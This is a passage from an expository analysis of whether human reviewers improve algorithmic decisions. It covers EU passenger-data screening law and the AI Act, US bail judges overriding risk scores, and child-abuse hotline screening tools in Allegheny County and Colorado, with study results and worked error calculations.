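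Lack of time doesn't look like the main threat to the reviews. The German unit had 100 staff in 2026. If they only reviewed cases, each would have about eleven per working day, although they also answer requests from investigators. The unit could measure its reviewers' mistakes by having a second official recheck a sample of rejected cases, or by adding test bookings for people who really are in the database, much as airports add fake bombs to luggage X-rays.

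### General rules on automated decisions

The PNR Directive is unusual in requiring both a check on each case and criteria fixed in advance. Most automated decisions in the EU come under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires less. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions where a contract requires such a decision, where the person explicitly consents, or where a law with suitable safeguards permits it. Under the first two exceptions, the person can still ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision.

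Article 22 doesn't say how good the human review has to be, so a company might hope to avoid the rule by having a clerk approve every automated recommendation. In the *SCHUFA* case of 2023, the EU's highest court made this harder by ruling that a credit score can itself be the automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

The same court ruled on the right to an explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to the customer's personal data. Telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, but handing over a complex formula would not. If the company claimed that the information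 was a trade secret, it would have to give the information to the regulator or a court, which would weigh the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation.

This is close to what Selbst's auditor does when he changes one input at a time. It can work for an opaque model, so the GDPR calls for an explanation of the result but doesn't require an interpretable model. The reasoning in the passenger case goes further, making opacity a reason to exclude a system altogether.

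Passengers can't rely on the GDPR once their data reach the unit. The Court of Justice of the European Union explained that the regulation covers the airlines' collection and transfer of the data, but a separate data protection directive for the police governs the matching. That directive also restricts solely automated decisions, but it doesn't include the logic behind those decisions in its list of what people can ask to see. The judgment partly fills this gap by requiring that passengers be able to understand how the criteria and the program work well enough to decide whether to go to court, though the authorities don't have to reveal the criteria at that stage.

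### The AI Act, and what applies now

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned the use of AI systems to predict, based solely on profiling or personality traits, whether a person will commit a crime. As with Berman's driver, the police need more than the prediction. The ban doesn't cover systems that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to a crime.

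Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that human overseers can understand the systems' limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse the output. Many systems used in policing and border control count as high-risk. For some systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police and border authorities where it would be disproportionate.

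A second reviewer helps most when the software is usually wrong, and can reduce accuracy when it is usually right. Suppose an equally good colleague, judging independently, joins the careful reviewer from the first example, who keeps 90% of true flags and half of the false ones. If a flag is kept only when both agree, 81% of the true flags and 25% of the false ones remain. With 100 flags at 80% precision, correct decisions fall from 82 with one reviewer to about 80 with two, which is no better than with no review. With the 600 passenger matches, of which 100 were right, correct decisions rise from 340 with one reviewer to 456 with two.

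Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on the output of certain high-risk systems significantly affects them. The agency must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. It does not have to show how the model calculated its output. Other laws can restrict the right.

As of October 2026, the AI Act's ban on predicting crime from profiling alone applies, as do the GDPR, the police data directive and the PNR Directive. An amendment this year postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, including Article 14, to 2 December 2027 for uses such as policing and border control, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act, but it covers only decisions made with high-risk systems, so it will probably have little practical effect before those duties apply.

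The AI Act may not cover the German patterns even after 2027. Its definition of AI leaves out systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people, and a pattern that a customs officer has drafted from known smuggling methods is probably such a rule. The passenger judgment excludes self-learning systems, which encourages governments to use human-written rules instead, and the AI Act would require neither oversight nor an explanation for those.

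## Bail decisions in which judges override a risk score

European law provides for human review of algorithmic decisions in the hope that reviewers will catch the algorithm's mistakes. American bail courts provide some of the best evidence on whether they do, because judges there see risk scores and often decide against them, and there are records of what many of the defendants did next.

Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home until the case ends or must wait in jail. The defendant has not been convicted, so judges are supposed to release most people. Their main worry is that a released defendant will miss a court date or commit a new crime, both of which researchers call pretrial misconduct. A risk score, usually a points total based on age and criminal record, estimates that risk and often comes with a recommendation.

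A false positive is a defendant whom the judge detains but who would have come to court and avoided a new arrest. A false negative is one whom the judge releases and who then misses court or is arrested again. A harsh override, in which the judge detains someone despite a recommendation to release, can prevent false negatives but risks false positives. A lenient override does the reverse. A court's overall override rate doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of override.

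### The error that leaves no record

Judges who make bail decisions find out about their false negatives but not their false positives, the reverse of police who search homes for weapons. If a judge releases a man who then robs a shop, the mistake appears in the court's records and perhaps in the newspapers. But if she jails a man, the records look the same whether he would have robbed a shop or caused no trouble.

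Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the judge's decision determines which defendants get a label (misconduct or no misconduct). One solution is to assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same score, but this works only if the judge had no information beyond the score. If she jailed a man because he had threatened a witness, and the score ignores threats, he was probably more dangerous than the released men with the same score.

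A better solution uses the fact that many courts assign judges to cases more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. Suppose two judges each hear 1,000 cases. The strict judge releases 700 people, of whom 84 commit misconduct, and the lenient judge releases 900, of whom 126 do. Because the two groups of defendants were similar, the lenient judge's 200 extra releases led to 42 extra cases of misconduct. The strict judge therefore held about 158 more people who would not have committed misconduct. This method can't identify those people, but measuring accuracy only requires knowing how many there were.

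This comparison covers only defendants whom the most lenient judge would release. To learn about defendants whom every judge would detain, researchers have to extrapolate the trend or test a range of assumptions.

### New York judges against a model

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, compared New York City judges' bail decisions with those of a machine-learning model that the judges had never seen. They used differences in leniency between judges to estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released, and varied their assumptions about the defendants whom even the most lenient judges detained.

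The model could have cut misconduct, mostly missed court dates, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number of people in jail by up to 41.9% without increasing misconduct. These estimates come from simulations, so they depend partly on assumptions about people who were not released.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review the research on judges and algorithms and describe where the judges went wrong. Judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk at nearly the same rate as those with a 48% risk. Stricter judges jailed additional defendants from all levels of risk, rather than just the next most dangerous. Judges also gave too much weight to the current charge. They tended to release high-risk defendants whose latest offence was minor and to treat low-risk defendants as dangerous if the charge was serious.

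Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a model to predict the judges' decisions instead of misconduct. Following its predictions would have led to less misconduct than the judges' actual decisions did. The model reproduced the judges' general habits, including the bad ones, but not the differences in how a judge treated similar defendants. Much of that variation was therefore probably noise.

Ashesh Rambachan reanalysed the same data in 2024, assuming less about what judges were trying to achieve. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report, he estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Letting an algorithm decide only the kinds of cases in which judges made these mistakes gave better results than letting judges decide every case. Letting the algorithm decide every case gave better or worse results than the judges did, depending on how one weighed jail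 against misconduct.

### Overrides by 62 judges

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines how judges use a model's advice, which the New York comparison between judges and a model can't show. It covers 37,855 cases heard by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges saw two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of new crime, along with the facts behind them. The system recommended detention for anyone with a 6 for new crime, about 16% of defendants, and release for everyone else.

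Judges overrode 18% of the recommendations. They detained 12% of the people recommended for release and released 54% of those recommended for detention. Detention here includes people who stayed in jail because they couldn't pay the bail the judge had set, so judges may not have intended to detain some of the people recommended for release.

A judge may depart from the recommendations because she prefers to release more people, which doesn't make her a bad predictor. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. For a judge who released 85% of her defendants, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the court had instead released the 85% with the lowest risk scores. To estimate misconduct among people whom judges had detained, they plotted misconduct against release rates across all the judges and extended the line to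 an imaginary judge who released everybody.

By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, their overrides raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 300 extra cases a year. An estimated 69% of the judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. The 90% figure is fairly reliable, but the 69% figure has a wide margin of error and could be as low as about 41%.

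About 15.9% of released defendants committed misconduct. If the judges had released everyone, an estimated 14.7% of all defendants would have done so. The jailed defendants therefore seem to have been less likely, on average, to commit misconduct if released than the defendants the judges did release. Releasing everyone would still have increased the number of cases of misconduct, from about 13 to 15 per 100 defendants, because more people would have been free to commit it.

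### Harsh and lenient overrides

Angelova and colleagues' figures also allow rough estimates of the misconduct rate for both kinds of override. Defendants released against a detention recommendation committed misconduct 14.8 percentage points more often than those released in line with a recommendation. Given the overall rate of 15.9%, the two groups' rates were about 29% and 14.3%. The estimated rate for everyone recommended for release, including those the judges jailed anyway, is 13.8%. Because this is lower than 14.3%, the jailed defendants would have had a lower rate than those released, about 10%.

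| Per 1,000 defendants | Harsh overrides | Lenient overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 100 | 86 |
| Correct | 10 (would have committed misconduct) | 61 (committed none) |
| Mistaken | 90 (detained needlessly) | 25 (committed misconduct) |

The lenient column is based on what released defendants did, but the harsh column depends on the extrapolation, so its true rate could be anywhere from zero to about 23%. Even at 23%, more than three-quarters of the harsh overrides would have been mistakes.

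If misconduct and needless detention count as equally bad errors, the lenient overrides removed more errors than they created, and the harsh overrides created more than they removed. Lenient overrides are worth having unless misconduct is more than about 2.4 times as bad as a needless detention. Harsh overrides are worth having only if misconduct is more than about nine times as bad. At a ratio of five, neither kind of override is worth having.

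The table also shows how the judges could do worse than the algorithm even though most of their lenient overrides turned out well. At a fixed release rate, each lenient override replaces a release the algorithm would have made. In effect, the judges jailed 86 people with a 10% risk and released 86 with a 29% risk in their place. That adds about 16 cases of misconduct per 1,000 defendants, or about 2 percentage points among those released, which is close to the 2.4 points that Angelova and colleagues estimated by a different method.

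### What the better judges did differently

About 10% of the judges beat the algorithm. Those who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second, so their success wasn't just luck. They overrode the algorithm as often as the other judges did, at similar scores and for defendants with similar records. Experience, sex, race, party and a law degree didn't predict which judges beat the algorithm. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to do so, though with only 62 judges that could easily be a quirk of this court.

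The better judges used the score's inputs much as the others did, so Angelova and colleagues looked at information the algorithm lacked. Judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, and spent less than five minutes on the hearing. The report gave details of the charge, the defendant's address and phone number, and any warning from a pretrial officer, for example that the defendant was a threat to a witness.

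The weaker judges were more likely than the better ones to jail people who lived out of state or had no phone number, although neither was a strong predictor of risk. They were also more likely to release people accused of violence against an adult, or people the officer had warned about, although both predicted misconduct. In a survey, the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race, while the better judges put more on mental health, drug or alcohol problems, and money. Knowing how much money a defendant has helps a judge who means to release him avoid setting bail he can't pay.

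The weaker judges also overreacted to cases in which somebody on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime. After they heard such a case, their release rate for unrelated defendants was 5.6 percentage points lower over the next four shifts. The better judges' release rate hardly changed.

These differences explain only part of the gap. The weaker group raised misconduct by 3.5 percentage points compared with the algorithm, and their predictable use of the record and the written report accounts for about 1 point of that. The remaining 2.5 points seem to come from inconsistency. The better group lowered misconduct by 1.5 points, but their predictable habits don't account for any of it, so they were mostly using information that isn't in the data. The division between the groups is also imprecise, because the researchers put a judge in the better group if she had more than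 a 10% chance of beating the algorithm.

Rich argued that a person can always add a relevant fact that the algorithm lacks. All 62 judges in this court had such facts in the written report, but most relied on the wrong ones.

### A randomised trial in Dane County

Random assignment of judges can show how well they use a score, but not what would happen if they never saw it. A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested that directly. It used the Public Safety Assessment, the published points scheme also used in the Kentucky comparison, and a formula that turned the score into a recommendation. Court staff calculated the score for every defendant but gave it to the judge only if the last digit of the case number was even (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*). In every case the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the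 incident, and sometimes heard from lawyers about the defendant's job, family or record.

The judge chose between a signature bond, which is a signed promise to return, and cash bail, which the defendant must pay to be released. Some defendants can pay, so cash bail doesn't always mean detention. A false positive in this trial is therefore a person who was required to pay cash bail but would have behaved on a signature bond.

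*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compares the judge's decisions with the recommendations in 1,891 cases, including those in which the judge did not see the recommendation.

| | Judge without the score | Judge with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Same as the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| More lenient than the recommendation | 20.7% | 17.1% |
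| Harsher than the recommendation | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Cash bail imposed | 25.2% | 25.6% |

Seeing the score made the judge slightly more likely to follow its recommendation, whether that was cash bail or a signature bond. The two changes cancelled out, so the share of defendants who got cash bail hardly changed. When shown the score, the judge still rejected 48% of the recommendations for cash bail and 11% of those for a signature bond, close to the 54% and 12% in the mid-Atlantic city.

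The trial can compare errors even though nobody knows how the people with cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Let q be the share of all defendants who would come to court if the judge gave them a signature bond. Some of them get one and duly come to court, which the records show. The rest are false positives, so

false positives = q − (share who got a signature bond and came to court).

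Randomisation makes q about the same with and without the score, so it cancels out when we subtract one group's false positive rate from the other's. We can therefore measure the difference between the two rates, even though we can't measure either rate itself. In the counts that Imai and colleagues published, 51.6% of defendants got a signature bond and came to court when the judge had no score, compared with 51.1% when the judge had one. False positives were therefore about half a percentage point higher with the score. False negatives, which can be observed directly, were 23.1% without the score and 23.3% with it. Both differences could easily be due to chance.

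For new crimes, the same calculation gives slightly fewer errors with the score, but this difference could also be due to chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues conclude that the score did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy. Imai and colleagues found what they call only suggestive evidence that the score made decisions milder for women and stricter for men with high scores. Both papers use interim data, which follow the first year's cases for a year.

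Older studies without random assignment are more favourable to risk tools. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 2019 meta-analysis by Viljoen and colleagues, which pooled 22 such studies and found that where courts used risk tools, the odds of incarceration were 37% lower and the odds of reoffending were 15% lower. More than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias, so the trial probably deserves more weight, even though it covers only one county.

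### Why the score alone did worse in Wisconsin

No defendant in Dane County had bail set by the score alone, but Ben-Michael and colleagues could calculate upper and lower limits on the errors the court would have made by following every recommendation. For missed court dates and new violent crimes, the recommendations alone would have produced significantly more errors than the judge, with or without the score. The extra errors were mostly false positives. Replacing the judge with a large language model also produced worse decisions.

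This can be consistent with the finding that 90% of the judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than their algorithm, because the two studies tested different things. Angelova and colleagues held each judge's release rate fixed, so they tested only whether the judge or the algorithm ranked defendants by risk more accurately. Ben-Michael and colleagues evaluated the recommendations as they stood, which called for cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the judge imposed it in about 25%. Fewer than 30% of the defendants missed court, and about 6% committed a new violent crime. When misconduct is that uncommon, a stricter rule adds many false positives and prevents relatively few false negatives.

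So perhaps the Wisconsin score ranked people well but its threshold was too strict. Imai and colleagues similarly concluded that the score's recommendations may be needlessly severe unless a new crime does enough harm to justify them.

The direction of the overrides also matters. Without the score, the Dane County judge was more lenient than the recommendation about twice as often as the judge was harsher. In the mid-Atlantic city, where the system recommended detention for only 16% of defendants, harsh overrides outnumbered lenient ones. If lenient overrides of a strict system tend to remove errors and harsh overrides of a lenient system tend to create them, equally skilled judges could improve decisions in Dane County and worsen them in the other city.

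### Recommendations as cover in Kentucky

A recommendation can also change a judge's decision without telling her anything new. Kentucky judges had been getting risk scores without recommendations. In June 2011, they began to get recommendations too, but only when the score was below a cut-off (Plausibly Exogenous, *Algorithmic Help*, 2023). This policy change separates the effect of the advice from the effect of the prediction, because bail decisions changed even when the predictions didn't (Camner McKay, *Who decides?*, 2025).

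The economist Alex Albright used this change in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2023) and found that recommendations of leniency increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. The suggested explanation is that a recommendation reduces the blame a judge faces for a mistake. If a defendant commits a crime after she released him on her own judgement, people will blame her, but if the official tool had recommended release, she can cite that recommendation in her defence.

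Selective labels create a bias toward detention. False negatives can end up in the newspapers and false positives almost never do, so a judge who worries about her reputation will detain too many people. A recommendation to release would help to offset this bias by protecting her from blame for the error that people notice. It would protect her just as well if the tool were inaccurate, so the rise in lenient decisions doesn't by itself show that judges were releasing the right people.

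### Judges who want something else

All these comparisons assume that the judge is trying to predict misconduct. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) argues that accuracy may not be a court's only goal, or its most important one. It also argues that even when accuracy is the goal, a judge may have reason to override a score because the data may contain an error or the case may be unusual. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi add that differences in leniency between judges can reflect a preference for one kind of error over the other. A judge who would rather risk ten missed court dates than jail one harmless person isn't making a mistake when she releases somebody with a high score.

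Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, so they compared a lenient judge only with an equally lenient algorithm. The law in the city they studied allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, but judges may still have other aims. A judge might care more about violence than about missed court dates, or might accept some extra misconduct to treat racial groups more equally.

The researchers tested whether the judges were trying to prevent the most harmful misconduct or to reduce racial gaps. When each type of misconduct was weighted by its cost to society, 91% of the judges still did worse than the algorithm. About a third of the judges produced smaller racial gaps than the algorithm among defendants with the same risk, but these tended to be the more accurate judges, so the less accurate judges were not giving up accuracy for fairness. These tests rule out the most defensible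 aims the judges might have had, but not every aim.

Some judges also have the less respectable aim of keeping their jobs. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before an election, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. They returned to normal soon afterward, and misconduct rates changed little throughout. A count of overrides would have shown compliance improving during the campaign, though the judges' decisions were no more accurate.

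The objection is much stronger at sentencing, where judges may lawfully consider punishment and deterrence as well as risk. In Virginia, a risk tool introduced in 2003 recommended alternatives to prison for low-risk offenders. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's summary of a 2024 study by Stevenson and Doleac, judges often departed from the recommendations, and the tool's influence declined over time. An offender's age, marital status and employment predicted more lenient departures. A judge can reasonably treat youth as a reason for mercy even though it usually raises the predicted risk, so it would be a mistake to count her decision as a failed prediction.

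Race also predicted departures, with black offenders getting longer sentences, and no lawful aim of sentencing explains that. The objection therefore justifies only some overrides, and an override rate doesn't show which ones.

Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the Virginia tool. In the simulation, fewer people went to prison, sentences were shorter, and recidivism was slightly higher. They assumed that imprisoned offenders would have behaved like released offenders with the same score. If judges were instead using information the score leaves out to imprison the more dangerous people at each score, the true rise in recidivism would be larger.

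Judges may also be wrong about what they are weighing. In bail studies by Dhami and Ayton (2001), cited by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, a simple rule using only two factors best described how 75.5% of the participants decided. In a 1975 study, judges said they considered the charge, the defendant's record, employment and local ties, but they seemed to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. If required to give reasons, the judges would have listed more factors than they were using.

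Laboratory experiments pay people only for accurate predictions, so participants don't have to think about punishment, fairness or an election. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Green and Chen (2019) found that participants who saw an algorithm's risk estimate predicted better than those who didn't, but still did significantly worse than the algorithm. In a 2019 experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing the algorithm's advice. The participants were members of the public reading short case summaries, so the results don't transfer directly to judges. But departing from the algorithm made their predictions worse, even though accuracy was their only aim.

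## Child-abuse hotline calls screened by score and by social worker

In the mid-Atlantic city, nine in ten bail judges predicted misconduct less accurately than the risk score when they overrode it. Social workers who screen calls to child-abuse hotlines seem to do better, although how much better depends on what counts as a correct decision. After each call they must decide, often within minutes, whether to send an investigator to the family. A needless visit can be intrusive and frightening, but failing to send someone can leave a child with an adult who is hurting them.

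A 2021 American Civil Liberties Union survey found that 26 states had considered using predictive analytics in child welfare, according to *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023). The most closely studied tool is in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh.

### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

The county introduced the tool in August 2016. State law already required an investigation whenever a caller alleged abuse as the statute defines it. According to *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026), the tool therefore matters only for the other calls, which are the large majority and mostly concern neglect.

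The first version combined two models. One estimated how likely someone was to report the child again within two years if the county didn't investigate. The other estimated how likely the child was to enter foster care within two years if the county did investigate. Both used county records, such as earlier reports about the family, criminal history and use of public assistance. Each model gave every child on the call a score from 1 to 20, and the screen showed only the highest of these scores.

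If any child scored 18 or more for risk of foster care placement, the county investigated by default. A supervisor could override this but had to document the reasons (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*). The county thus required an explanation only when a supervisor rejected a flag.

The county has since changed the tool several times. The third version, from July 2019, was still the latest when Rittenhouse and colleagues wrote, and it predicts only removal from home. Under the rules they describe, the county investigates by default if the score is above 17 and at least one child is 16 or younger. If the score is below 11 and every child is 12 or older, the tool recommends no investigation, but staff can order one without a supervisor's special approval. Staff can therefore override the tool more easily to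 investigate a family than to leave it alone.

The caseworker who takes the call looks up the family's records and makes a recommendation before running the tool. A supervisor then decides after seeing the recommendation and the score. Staff handle low-scored calls as well as high-scored ones, so their review can catch false negatives as well as false positives, but only for children who have been reported.

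### Seventeen months of wrong scores

For more than a year after the launch, a technical fault gave some families the wrong score. Database queries that should have counted things like earlier child-welfare cases sometimes returned zero. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used the fault to test whether workers could tell when the tool was wrong, which no agency could ethically have tested by producing wrong scores on purpose.

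De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated each score from the county's records and compared it with the score the workers had seen. Most displayed scores were right or nearly right. The recalculated scores aren't perfect either, because records change as a case develops. If an investigation identified a different adult as the suspect, for example, the recalculated score might reflect something the worker couldn't have known. That could make workers look more perceptive than they were, though the researchers think such changes mattered less than the false zeros.

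The workers based their decisions on more than the displayed score. When it was between 11 and 15 but should have been higher, they ordered an investigation almost 60% of the time, compared with about 30% for other calls in the same range. They also investigated about 30% of the calls with the lowest displayed scores, but only a very small fraction of those whose recalculated scores were that low. They were worse at spotting scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale. When the screen displayed the default to investigate, they followed it 66% of the time overall and 57% of the time when the default was a mistake.

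The investigators' findings also suggest these decisions were sensible. In the 11 to 15 range, the county opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low, and for 15% of the others. The investigators don't see the score, so they weren't just agreeing with the tool.

Workers had information the faulty tool lacked, because they had heard the allegation and could look up the family's history in the same county system that was feeding zeros to the model. Many had also screened calls for years without a score, and that experience may matter. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of hotline screening, found that newer workers' decisions matched the scores more closely than those of colleagues who had worked before the tool was introduced. An agency might therefore get worse at catching such faults as its longer-serving staff leave.

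The screen showed neither the reasons for the score nor the inputs. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers might have discovered the fault if they had seen a list of inputs full of zeros. But they also think workers might have trusted the list and stopped checking the original records. The episode is good evidence for human review when reviewers have independent information, but it doesn't show whether an explanation would have helped.

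The evidence that overrides reduced errors is weaker. When the screen displayed a default to investigate, staff rejected it on 34% of calls. They rejected 43% of the mistaken defaults, so by the break-even rule they overrode more mistaken defaults than correct ones only if at least 40% of the defaults were mistaken. The true share was probably much lower. However, this calculation treats the recalculated default as the right decision, and a family can have a correctly calculated score of 19 without needing a visit.

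A comparison of the periods before and after the launch is more encouraging. The county investigated about 45% of these calls in both periods, but the share of investigations that led to no case fell from 63% to 56%. Because the total stayed about the same, the county conducted about 32 fewer investigations per 1,000 calls that led to no case and reached about 32 more families with a new or existing case. Here, the rise in precision suggests fewer false negatives, provided that the calls and the investigators' standards hadn't changed.

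### Race, and an accuracy result that reversed

Cheng and colleagues compared the workers' decisions with a hypothetical policy of investigating every family scoring 15 or more and nobody else. They found that the workers treated black and white children more equally than the tool alone would have, but that the tool alone would have been more accurate.

The county then told the researchers that their data contained errors. Some children had more than one identification number, and there was a better marker for families with open cases. In *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the work with corrected data, which reduced the number of post-launch records from 51,750 to 35,697.

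| | First analysis | Corrected data |
|---|---|---|
| Black children investigated, tool alone | 71.0% | 67.9% |
| White children investigated, tool alone | 51.0% | 50.0% |
| Black children investigated, workers with tool | 61.8% | 50.2% |
| White children investigated, workers with tool | 52.8% | 43.1% |
| Correct decisions, tool alone | 51.0% | 48.4% |
| Correct decisions, workers with tool | 46.5% | 50.4% |

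The finding about race still holds in the corrected data, where the gap between black and white children is 17.9 percentage points for the tool alone and 7.1 for the workers. The gap was 7.8 points before the tool existed, so the workers mostly prevented a new disparity rather than reducing an old one. Rittenhouse and colleagues, using data from 2010 to 2019, estimate that the tool's introduction narrowed the gap by about 3 points. They also call the comparison with the tool alone purely theoretical, since the county never meant to use it without people.

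The finding about accuracy reversed, and Stapleton and colleagues no longer think the data show whether the workers or the tool were more accurate. The threshold adds to the doubt. Cheng and colleagues set it at 15 partly so that the tool would select about as many families for investigation as the workers did, but in the corrected data it would have selected 59% of the black and white children, compared with the workers' 47%. The comparison therefore reflects both how many children were selected and how well they were chosen.

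A more basic problem is that the decision to investigate affects the outcomes Cheng and colleagues used to judge whether it was correct. They counted an investigation as correct if the child entered foster care within two years or someone reported the child again within two months, and a decision not to investigate as correct if neither happened. Suppose the tool would have flagged a child in real danger for investigation, but the worker decided not to investigate. Without a visit, the county is less likely to remove the child, so the tool's choice may count as a false positive. If a worker does send an investigator, the family gets help, and nobody reports it again, that success also counts as a false positive.

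Bail researchers have to guess what jailed defendants would have done if released. Researchers studying hotline screening can follow the children whom the county didn't investigate, but they still don't know what an investigation would have changed. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which affects any tool whose predictions influence the events it predicts.

### Why workers disagreed with the tool

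Cheng and colleagues also watched and interviewed 13 caseworkers and supervisors in 2021. One caseworker had a call about a single mother with four children. The call's score was 11, which the caseworker considered low. The caller alleged drug use, some of the children had serious dental problems, and there had been an earlier report of truancy. The caseworker recommended an investigation because of the combination, and would not have done so for just one or two of these concerns.

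Another call scored 20, the maximum, because the family had many earlier reports and had often used public mental health services. The caseworker wanted to screen it out, since the child was already in custody and a home visit would achieve nothing. The family may have been high-risk, as the score indicated, and the caseworker may still have been right not to send anybody.

Several workers thought the tool gave too much weight to a family's contact with public services. County records include a poor family's therapy but not a richer family's private therapy. Black families tend to have more contact with public services, so correcting for this overweighting would reduce the racial gap even if workers never considered race. Some workers did consider race, because they believed people report black families too readily.

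Workers may have thought of some of these reasons after making up their minds, even though the reasons sound plausible. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they ignored middling scores, noticed extreme ones, and rarely changed a decision to fit the score. When their decision differed from the score, caseworkers rationalised this by citing the algorithm's reliance on history and lack of context. Those are real weaknesses of such tools, but a worker could cite them against nearly any score, including a correct one.

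### A randomised trial in Colorado

The best evidence on whether a score helps children comes from a large Colorado county that used a similar tool. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a trial there that randomly assigned families to have their scores shown or hidden. The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children. It is part of a research programme led by Rhema Vaithianathan and Emily Putnam-Hornstein, and Vaithianathan developed both tools with colleagues. However, Grimon and Mills registered their design in advance and judged the results mainly by hospital records, which the tool's developers didn't have.

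Teams of about five social workers met each weekday to discuss new reports. Someone read out the caller's account and then looked up the score. If the family was in the group with hidden scores, no number appeared and the team carried on as usual. The score ran from 1 to 20 and estimated the risk of foster care within two years, from under 0.5% at a score of 1 to 48% at 20. It was based mostly on the family's past contact with child protection, and workers knew that it left out the new allegation. The tool gave no reasons for individual scores.

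The teams investigated about 30% of families whether or not they saw the scores, and seeing the scores didn't make them more likely to investigate high-scoring children. Yet injury-related hospital admissions fell by 21%, from about 166 to 132 per 1,000 children. If the tool had no effect, a difference that large would occur by chance about 7% of the time. A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment also fell, by an amount that would occur by chance 4.6% of the time. The index includes diagnosed maltreatment, but such diagnoses were too rare to show a clear effect on their own.

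Grimon and Mills suggest that the score helped teams who didn't follow it by saving them some of the work of piecing together a family's history, which left more attention for the new allegation. Teams with scores wrote slightly more in their notes about who lived in the household and what had changed recently. The children they decided not to investigate came to less harm afterwards than the children whom teams without scores turned away, and investigators found existing injuries more often in the homes that teams with scores sent them to. Both results are consistent with fewer false negatives and no extra investigations.

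A team could use a score of 19 to ask better questions and still decide against a visit. That decision would count toward the override rate as if the team had ignored the tool.

### Would the ranking have done better alone?

The county could not legally let the tool make its decisions, so Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened if it had. For the families whose scores were hidden, they imagined investigating the 30% of children with the highest scores. Where the workers' choice matched the one the tool would have made, Grimon and Mills used the child's actual hospital record.

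They had to make assumptions about the rest. They assumed that skipping the visit would have done no harm to children whom workers had investigated but the tool would have screened out. This assumption clearly favours the tool. They tried a range of possible benefits from a visit for children whom workers hadn't investigated but the tool would have selected for one.

Under realistic assumptions about those benefits, workers who could see the score did better than the tool alone, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Grimon and Mills conclude that people with the tool would outperform automation, which seems a little stronger than this result supports. Still, the workers did at least as well as a deliberately favorable estimate of the tool's performance. Relying on the tool alone would also have meant investigating more Hispanic and low-income children than workers did without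 it, with no sign that this would have protected those children better.

Grimon and Mills also considered a more modest change, requiring an investigation for the very highest scores. Among children who scored 20 but were not investigated, later harm was well above average when workers could not see the score and close to average when they could. A compulsory visit might have helped the children whose scores were hidden, but workers who could see the score had already found most of the children the rule was meant to help.

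### Removal is not the same as abuse

The tools predict foster care placement and new reports rather than abuse itself. Placement depends on what officials notice and what a court decides, and a new report depends on a teacher, neighbour or relative calling. A child therefore counts as safe if abuse stays hidden and as high-risk if a neighbour keeps making baseless calls.

The tool's apparent benefit in the Colorado trial depended on which outcome was measured. If Grimon and Mills had looked only at new reports or removals, they would have found no clear benefit. The trial was also too small to detect even fairly large changes in removals. New reports from the police, which tend to be more reliable, fell by 12.5%, while those from schools rose by 7.6%. Either change could be due to chance, but they illustrate why the total number of reports is a poor measure of harm.

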